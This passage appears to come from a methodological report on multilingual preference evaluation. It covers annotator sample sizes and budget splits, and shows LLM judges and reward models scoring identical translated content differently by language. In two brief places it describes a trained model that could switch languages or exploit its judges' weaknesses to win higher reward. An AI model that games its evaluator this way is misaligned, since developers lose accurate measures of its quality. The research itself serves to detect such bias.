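| 50 | 109 | 5,420 |
| 200 | 86 | 17,190 |

However many comparisons one annotator makes, they count as at most 1/0.05 = 20 independent comparisons, so getting the equivalent of 1,570 takes at least 1,570/20, or about 79, annotators. SEA-SafeguardBench had three Filipino and 15 Thai annotators. In a preference study, a team of three per language could reliably detect only differences of at least about 26 points, and a team of 15 only those of at least about 11.

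The number of people is therefore as important to report as the number of ratings. MENLO has about 1,720 annotations per language variety. Its main table lists a total of 1,934 annotators across the four quality dimensions, which would be about 41 per variety. Its appendix describes three vendor annotators per language and, in most cases, one expert. The two figures may refer to different things, since three could be the number working on each item. If the correlation were 0.05, the annotations in one variety would be worth about 565 independent judgements if they came from 41 people, but only about 77 if they came from four.

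All of this assumes that annotators judge many different prompts. If everyone judged the same 20, the result might not hold for others.

### Dividing a fixed budget

A developer with a fixed budget has to choose between more languages, more annotators per language and more shared anchor items. Suppose the budget is $100,000. Each language has a fixed cost of $8,000, each accepted annotator costs $30 to find, and each comparison costs $1. Every annotator judges 50 pairs of responses written in their own language. In designs with anchors, every annotator also judges ten pairs that are the same in all languages, which cost another $1,000 per language to translate and check.

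| Languages | Annotators per language | Anchor pairs | Total cost | Smallest difference between languages detected with 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 270 | 10 | $99,900 | 3 points |
| 5 | 110 | 10 | $94,500 | 5 points |
| 10 | 25 | None | $100,000 | 10 points |
| 10 | 11 | 10 | $99,900 | 16 points |

Five languages with 110 annotators each is a good choice for comparing languages, and it leaves $5,500 for replacing people who drop out. Ten languages without anchors is better for a developer who only wants to know which model people prefer in each language, since 25 annotators are enough to distinguish a win rate of about 57% from an even split. Ten languages with anchors is the worst of the four options, because 11 annotators per language are too few for either purpose.

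Having each annotator make fewer comparisons would lower the cost. The cost is lowest when the number of comparisons per annotator is the square root of (*S*/*c*) · (1 − ρ)/ρ, where *S* is the cost of finding an annotator and *c* the cost of a comparison. Here that is about 24. Excluding the anchors, 141 annotators making 24 comparisons each would cost about $7,600 per language, compared with $8,700 for 109 annotators making 50 each. But the developer would have to find 32 more qualified people in every language, and a small pool may not have that many.

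Anchors, the responses shared across languages, cost $10,500 in the five-language design. Spending that money on 26 more annotators per language instead would lower the smallest detectable difference from 5 points to about 4.5. The win rates would look just as convincing without anchors, but the developer couldn't tell whether a gap between Hindi and French arose because speakers choose differently or because the new model writes worse in one of the languages.

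## Whether automated judges rate alike across languages

A developer who can't find or afford enough Amharic annotators can have a language model rate the responses instead, at little cost per rating. Reward models already take annotators' place during training. Using one model for every language also avoids differences between groups of annotators, who may be students in one country and professionals in another. The ratings would then share a common scale across languages if the model gives the same response the same score in each. This is easier to check with a model than with people, because one model can rate every translation of a response.

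### The same responses in 23 languages

Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026), in *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, tested whether four LLM judges and four reward models rate alike across languages. Every evaluator scored 400 responses from RewardBench and its translated version, M-RewardBench, in each of 23 languages. The judges gave whole numbers from 1 to 5, following instructions in the language of the response. The reward models received only the prompt and the response, and the researchers standardised these models' scores. People had rejected all the responses in favour of better ones, so most scores had room to rise.

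| Language | Average of four judges (1 to 5) | Average of four reward models (standardised) |
|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 3.71 | 0.22 |
| Greek | 3.51 | 0.54 |
| Hebrew | 3.44 | 0.29 |
| Chinese | 3.33 | −0.38 |
| English | 3.25 | −0.54 |
| French | 3.23 | −0.30 |
| Italian | 3.20 | −0.07 |

Languages with less text on the web tended to score higher. For the reward models, the Spearman correlation between a language's score and its share of the pages in Common Crawl, a large collection of web text, was −0.81, where −1 would mean that every language with a smaller share had a higher score. The association was weaker for the judges. The paper's table classes 17 of the 23 languages as high-resource, including Hindi, and none as low-resource, so the result may not hold for a language like Amharic.

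Not every judge followed the pattern. M-Prometheus, the only one trained specifically to judge in several languages, gave the Arabic responses an average of about 2.6 and the English ones 2.9. The choice of judge affected scores more than the language did. Another judge, Aya Expanse, gave the same English responses an average of 3.8, so a developer who used different judges for different languages could create a larger gap than the one in the table.

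### How far translation could explain the gap

The comparison assumes that the translations are equally good and keep each response's faults. Zhou and colleagues say professional translators produced them, but Gureja and colleagues used Google Translate. Zhang and colleagues found that LLM judges prefer machine-translated text, and this preference could produce much of the pattern in the table. English, the only language with no translated text, had the lowest score from the reward models. A translation can also repair a fault, such as a grammatical mistake, in which case a higher score would be correct.

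Researchers could test this by translating the Hindi versions back into English and scoring the result. If the back-translated text scored higher than the original English, translation would be at least part of the cause.

Translated instructions are a less likely explanation. They could have affected the judges, whose instructions changed language along with the responses, but the reward models had no instructions and still scored responses in most other languages above those in English.

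### One threshold for every language

Developers usually test evaluators by pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs in which the evaluator scores the preferred response higher. This measure can't reveal a constant shift in scores between languages. Zhou and colleagues report accuracy above 90%. Many combinations of evaluator, language and task reached that level, but the averages for the eight evaluators ranged from 80.0% to 90.9%. These figures count ties as correct, which inflates the accuracy of judges that give only whole numbers.

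A shift in scores matters when a developer uses them to decide which responses to accept. The researchers set one threshold for all languages at the median score. On the harder chat prompts, the share of responses that the reward models accepted differed by up to 43 percentage points between languages. Even among languages where accuracy was above 95%, the difference reached 34 points.

On safety prompts, the reward model Skywork-LLaMA accepted 23% of the rejected responses in English and 67% in Ukrainian. For the prompt "Why does free speech lead to hate speech?", the rejected response treated the premise as true. The model scored this response −4.51 in English and +3.57 in Ukrainian, so a filter with a single threshold blocked the English version and let the Ukrainian one through.

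The simplest correction is to subtract each language's average deviation from the overall mean, which is equivalent to giving each language its own threshold. This reduced the average gap in acceptance rates from 33.4 points to 11.6. The correction is fair here because the content was the same in every language. With ordinary responses, it would also erase real differences in quality, as it does with people's ratings.

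The remaining gap has two sources. Scores varied more in some languages than in others, with a standard deviation of 5.92 in English but about 4.7 in Persian, Turkish and Hindi. Some responses also scored unusually high or low in particular languages, which accounted for 18.8% of the remaining variation.

Using a separate threshold for each language also requires software that identifies the language correctly. Zhou and colleagues wrapped Hindi prompts in English text, and a commonly used language detector labelled 44% of them as English. Under the lower English threshold, the reward model accepted 75% of the responses instead of the intended 50%.

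During training, a constant bonus for Hindi cancels out when the developer compares responses to the same prompt, but only if all of the responses are in Hindi. Zhou and colleagues warn that a model could learn to switch languages for a higher reward, although they didn't train one to test this.

### Uncertainty as a possible cause

Models generally perform worse in lower-resource languages, so one might expect lower scores there. Zhou and colleagues suggest that a model has a less definite standard for good text in a language it knows less well, and scores the text higher as a result. To test this, they measured how surprising each response was to the language model on which the reward model was built:

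surprise = −Σ log *P*(next token, given the prompt and the tokens so far)

The sum is large when the model assigns low probabilities to the tokens that come next. For one Llama model, the sum averaged 3,603 in English and 9,441 in Hebrew for the same content. The researchers used the sum rather than the average per token because models split unfamiliar languages into more tokens, which makes the per-token average nearly the same across languages.

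Languages with more surprising text received higher scores. The rank correlation was 0.81 when the researchers averaged over all four reward models, and 0.35 to 0.67 for individual models. But surprise can't fully explain the differences, because in nearly every test a response's language still helped predict its score after the researchers accounted for surprise. Within a single language, more surprising responses tended to score higher on reasoning tasks, but three of the four reward models tended to score them lower on the harder chat prompts.

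The cause is therefore still unknown. Hebrew, Hindi and Greek differ from English in script, amount of training text and how models split them into tokens, and 23 languages are too few to separate the effects of these differences.

### A shift or a narrower range

The earlier *MM-EVAL* (Son, Yoon and colleagues, 2024) found a different pattern in a much larger set of 122 languages. Evaluators scored reading-comprehension exercises translated by humans, with 50 items per language. Each good response was a complete exercise, and each bad one combined a passage, question and answers from different exercises, so that it made no sense. The less web text a language had, the closer the scores were to the middle, with bad responses scoring too high and good ones too low.

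The researchers summarise this with a Language Consistency Index. They subtract the average score of the bad responses from that of the good ones in each language, divide this gap by the largest gap in any language, and average the results. An invented example shows what the index detects:

| Language | Good responses | Bad responses | Gap | Gap divided by the largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 4.0 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 1.0 |
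| Hindi | 4.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 1.0 |
| Amharic | 3.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.4 |

The index is (1.0 + 1.0 + 0.4)/3 = 0.8. Amharic lowers it because the evaluator barely distinguishes good responses from bad ones in that language. Every Hindi score is half a point too high, but this doesn't affect the index because the half point cancels when the scores of bad responses are subtracted from those of good ones. An evaluator could therefore have a perfect index of 1 and still need a different threshold for every language.

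The example also suggests how the two studies might fit together. Zhou and colleagues scored only rejected responses, and someone who scored only the bad responses in the example would find the judge equally lenient in Hindi and Amharic. What looks like a uniform rise in scores in lower-resource languages could therefore partly be a narrower range between bad and good responses. The narrower spread of scores that Zhou and colleagues found in Hindi and Persian is consistent with this. Scoring the preferred responses as well would settle the question. The answer matters because subtracting a constant from every score would be wrong if good responses in a language already score too low.

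Closed commercial models had an index of about 0.8 or more, while open judges and reward models rarely exceeded 0.6. Son and colleagues also read the explanations that one open judge, Prometheus 2, gave for its scores. It gave an incoherent exercise a 1 in English because the passage and question were unrelated, but gave the Amharic version a 5 and praised how well the passage supported the question.

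### What newer models have changed

In 2023, the usual worry about automated judges was that they gave everything a high score. *Are Large Language Model-based Evaluators the Solution to Scaling Up Multilingual Evaluation?* (Hada, Gumma and colleagues, 2023) compared GPT-4's scores with more than 20,000 human judgements. Three native speakers scored each text 0, 1 or 2 on qualities such as how natural it sounded. They disagreed on about 26% of the Brazilian Portuguese and Chinese texts, and GPT-4 almost never gave those texts less than a 2. When the researchers shuffled a tenth of the words in each text, GPT-4's scores for naturalness didn't fall at all for Chinese and Japanese on one task.

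High overall agreement had hidden the problem because most of the texts were good, so a judge that gave every text a 2 would still agree with people on most of them. GPT-4 also powered the application that wrote the texts, so it may have favoured its own style.

Newer models make finer distinctions, but their ratings still differ between languages. Zhou and colleagues repeated part of their test with GPT-4.1-mini and with Qwen3-32B, which reasons before it answers. On safety prompts, the highest and lowest language averages differed by 0.63 of a point for GPT-4.1-mini and by 1.28 for Qwen3-32B. With the same threshold for every language, GPT-4.1-mini's acceptance rates differed by 14 to 20 percentage points between languages. More capable models than these are now available, and developers should test whichever one they plan to use.

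### Rating two responses side by side

The identical translations above test whether an evaluator is consistent, but not whether it agrees with native speakers. For MENLO, Whitehouse and colleagues compared judges' ratings with people's in 47 language varieties. Each judge rated responses from 1 to 5 in three ways: one at a time, one at a time after seeing three graded examples, and two at once. The table gives macro-F1. The F1 for a rating of 4, for example, combines the share of the judge's 4s that people also rated 4 with the share of people's 4s that the judge also rated 4. Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores for all five ratings, so a judge can't do well by always giving the most common rating.

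| Judge | One response | One response, with graded examples | Two responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 23.1 | 31.2 | 35.5 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 27.9 | 30.5 | 37.5 |
| o3 | 26.5 | 27.9 | 35.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 32.2 | 33.8 | 38.5 |

Rating two responses side by side raised macro-F1 by up to 12.4 points, more than the graded examples did. But GPT-4.1 still identified the winner, or a tie, in only 59% of pairs, far below the accuracy on M-RewardBench, where one response in each pair is usually clearly worse. Training a judge on MENLO's ratings helped, but accuracy still varied widely by language. A trained version of Qwen3-4B was right in 82% of Turkish pairs and 38% of Bengali ones. Random guessing among win, loss and tie would be right in a third of pairs.

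Side-by-side rating helps within a language but may not make scores more comparable between languages. If a model's Amharic responses are all poor, the better of two may get a 4 because it looks good next to the other, while an English response of the same quality gets a 2 because it appears next to an excellent one.

A second MENLO experiment shows that a judge can agree with people at first and stop agreeing later. Whitehouse and colleagues used their trained Qwen3-4B judge as a reward model to improve a language model's answers. People in ten languages and a different trained judge then rated the answers from before and after:

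| Raters | Before | After | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 3.31 | 3.67 | 0.36 |
| LLM judge | 3.36 | 4.22 | 0.86 |

Before the language model's training, the judge's average rating was within 0.05 of people's. Afterwards, the judge's ratings showed more than twice the improvement that people's did, a problem that checking the judge only on the earlier answers would not have revealed. The researchers suspect that judges give higher ratings to an exaggerated imitation of native style. Both judges were also trained on the same ratings, so they may have shared weaknesses that the language model learned to exploit.

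### Whether judges have human response styles

Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, tested language models in English, German and Polish and found that they leaned towards answering "no", whether "no" meant agreement or disagreement. The study was looking for the human habit of agreeing, which models might have picked up from the human-written text they learn from.

This could make judges and people seem to disagree when they don't. Suppose that 60% of a model's responses are helpful, that people say "yes" five points too often and that a judge says "no" five points too often. The question then determines who appears stricter:

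| Question | "Yes" from people | "Yes" from the judge | Share that seems helpful to people | Share that seems helpful to the judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is this response helpful? | 65% | 55% | 65% | 55% |
| Is this response unhelpful? | 45% | 35% | 55% | 65% |

Asking both questions and averaging the results gives 60% for both. Having the judge simply choose between two responses avoids the problem, as it does with people.

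Judges are also sensitive to how fully the scale is explained. When Whitehouse and colleagues removed the rubrics and left only the five labels, GPT-4.1's macro-F1 for single responses fell from 32.2 to 22.3. For two responses side by side, it fell by only about one point, since the judge could compare them with each other. Translating the instructions can matter too, as Wiyono and colleagues found with GPT-4.1 in Indonesian. Developers comparing judge scores between languages therefore have to keep the format the same, as with human annotators.

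### The language of the question and the society it is about

Some developers may want a judge to predict how people in a particular country would rate a response, rather than apply one standard everywhere. Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026) tested a similar ability in *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*. In an earlier survey, more than 25,000 people in 90 societies had rated the appropriateness of 150 scenarios, such as laughing at a funeral, from −2.5 to 2.5. The researchers asked GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to estimate each society's average rating.

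The models made societies look too similar. Their estimates varied between societies less than half as much as the survey's averages did. They were also poor at identifying which societies found a scenario more acceptable, with an average correlation of 0.23 to 0.33 with the survey. They did much better on kissing and flirting than on talking or reading a newspaper. The models still understated the differences between societies when they used a scale of 0 to 100 or were asked directly how appropriate the behaviour was.

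Response style may explain some of the missing variation. The survey's averages reflect how people in each society use the scale as well as what they find appropriate, so a model that captured the norms perfectly but not the rating habits would still underestimate the differences. Most survey respondents were also students, but asking GPT-5 about students specifically barely improved its estimates.

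These estimates came from English prompts. Using each society's own language would seem an obvious improvement, but it changes two things at once. If a model gives different answers about Germany in German and about Turkey in Turkish, the cause may be the society or the language. Eriksson and colleagues separated the two by asking about Brazil, China, Germany and Turkey in all four countries' languages. Invented numbers for two of the countries show how this works:

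| | About Germany | About Turkey |
|---|---|---|
| Asked in German | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Asked in Turkish | 0.8 | 0.4 |

With local-language prompts alone, the difference would be 1.0 − 0.4 = 0.6. Within either row, where the language stays the same, the societies differ by 0.4, so the other 0.2 comes from the language of the question.

In a comparison of 16 societies, prompting models in local languages made their estimates of survey answers somewhat more accurate and increased the differences between societies. But when the researchers prompted the models about each society in different languages, the extra variation matched the survey better for only two of the four models. Algeria and Saudi Arabia provided a particularly clear test because the survey used the same Arabic questionnaire in both. No model reproduced the measured difference between the two countries when prompted in either English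 or Arabic. Prompting a judge in Arabic instead of English may therefore change its scores without making them more accurate for Algerians.

Models can still lean toward one country when the prompt names none. When Eriksson and colleagues named no society, three of the four models gave answers closest to those the same model had estimated for the United States. For the fourth model, the United States was the second-closest match.

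### Replacing, linking or checking human ratings

An automated judge can most safely replace people when choosing between two models within one language, after native speakers have rated a sample of the same kind of responses and mostly agreed with the judge. The developer needs to repeat this check whenever the judge, the prompt or the language model changes, especially after training a model on the judge's scores. MENLO's Bengali result shows that a judge's good performance in one language may not carry over to another.

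Linking two languages through an automated judge is riskier than linking them through bilingual annotators. In the earlier example, Hindi speakers gave Hindi responses an average of 4.0, and English speakers gave English responses 3.6. Suppose a judge gives both sets 3.8. If the judge uses the same scale in both languages, the responses are equally good and the Hindi speakers are 0.4 more generous. But if it scores identical content 0.46 higher in Hindi, as the four judges in the 23-language study did on average, the Hindi responses are worse and the Hindi speakers are 0.86 more generous. Developers can measure this offset by having the judge score carefully translated responses of varied quality, including good ones, but the offset may differ for other kinds of responses.

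Automated judges are better suited to checking human ratings. A judge with a fixed version and prompt can score every response that a Hindi team rates. A sudden change in the difference between its scores and the team's suggests that the team's standards have drifted or that the responses have changed. Native speakers can also reread the responses on which the judge and the team disagree most. Neither use requires the judge's Hindi and English scores to be on the same scale.

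Hada and colleagues recommend calibrating judges against native speakers in every language. This requires relatively few ratings. If the difference between the judge's score and a person's has a standard deviation of 1.2, 200 independent ratings estimate the average difference to within about 0.17 of a point. But a judge calibrated against Hindi speakers predicts their ratings, including how strict or generous they are. Calibrating on translations of the same content, as Zhou and colleagues did, makes the judge's scores more consistent across languages, but may move them away from the scores Hindi speakers would give. A safety filter probably needs calibration on translations, while a forecast of user satisfaction needs calibration against native speakers.
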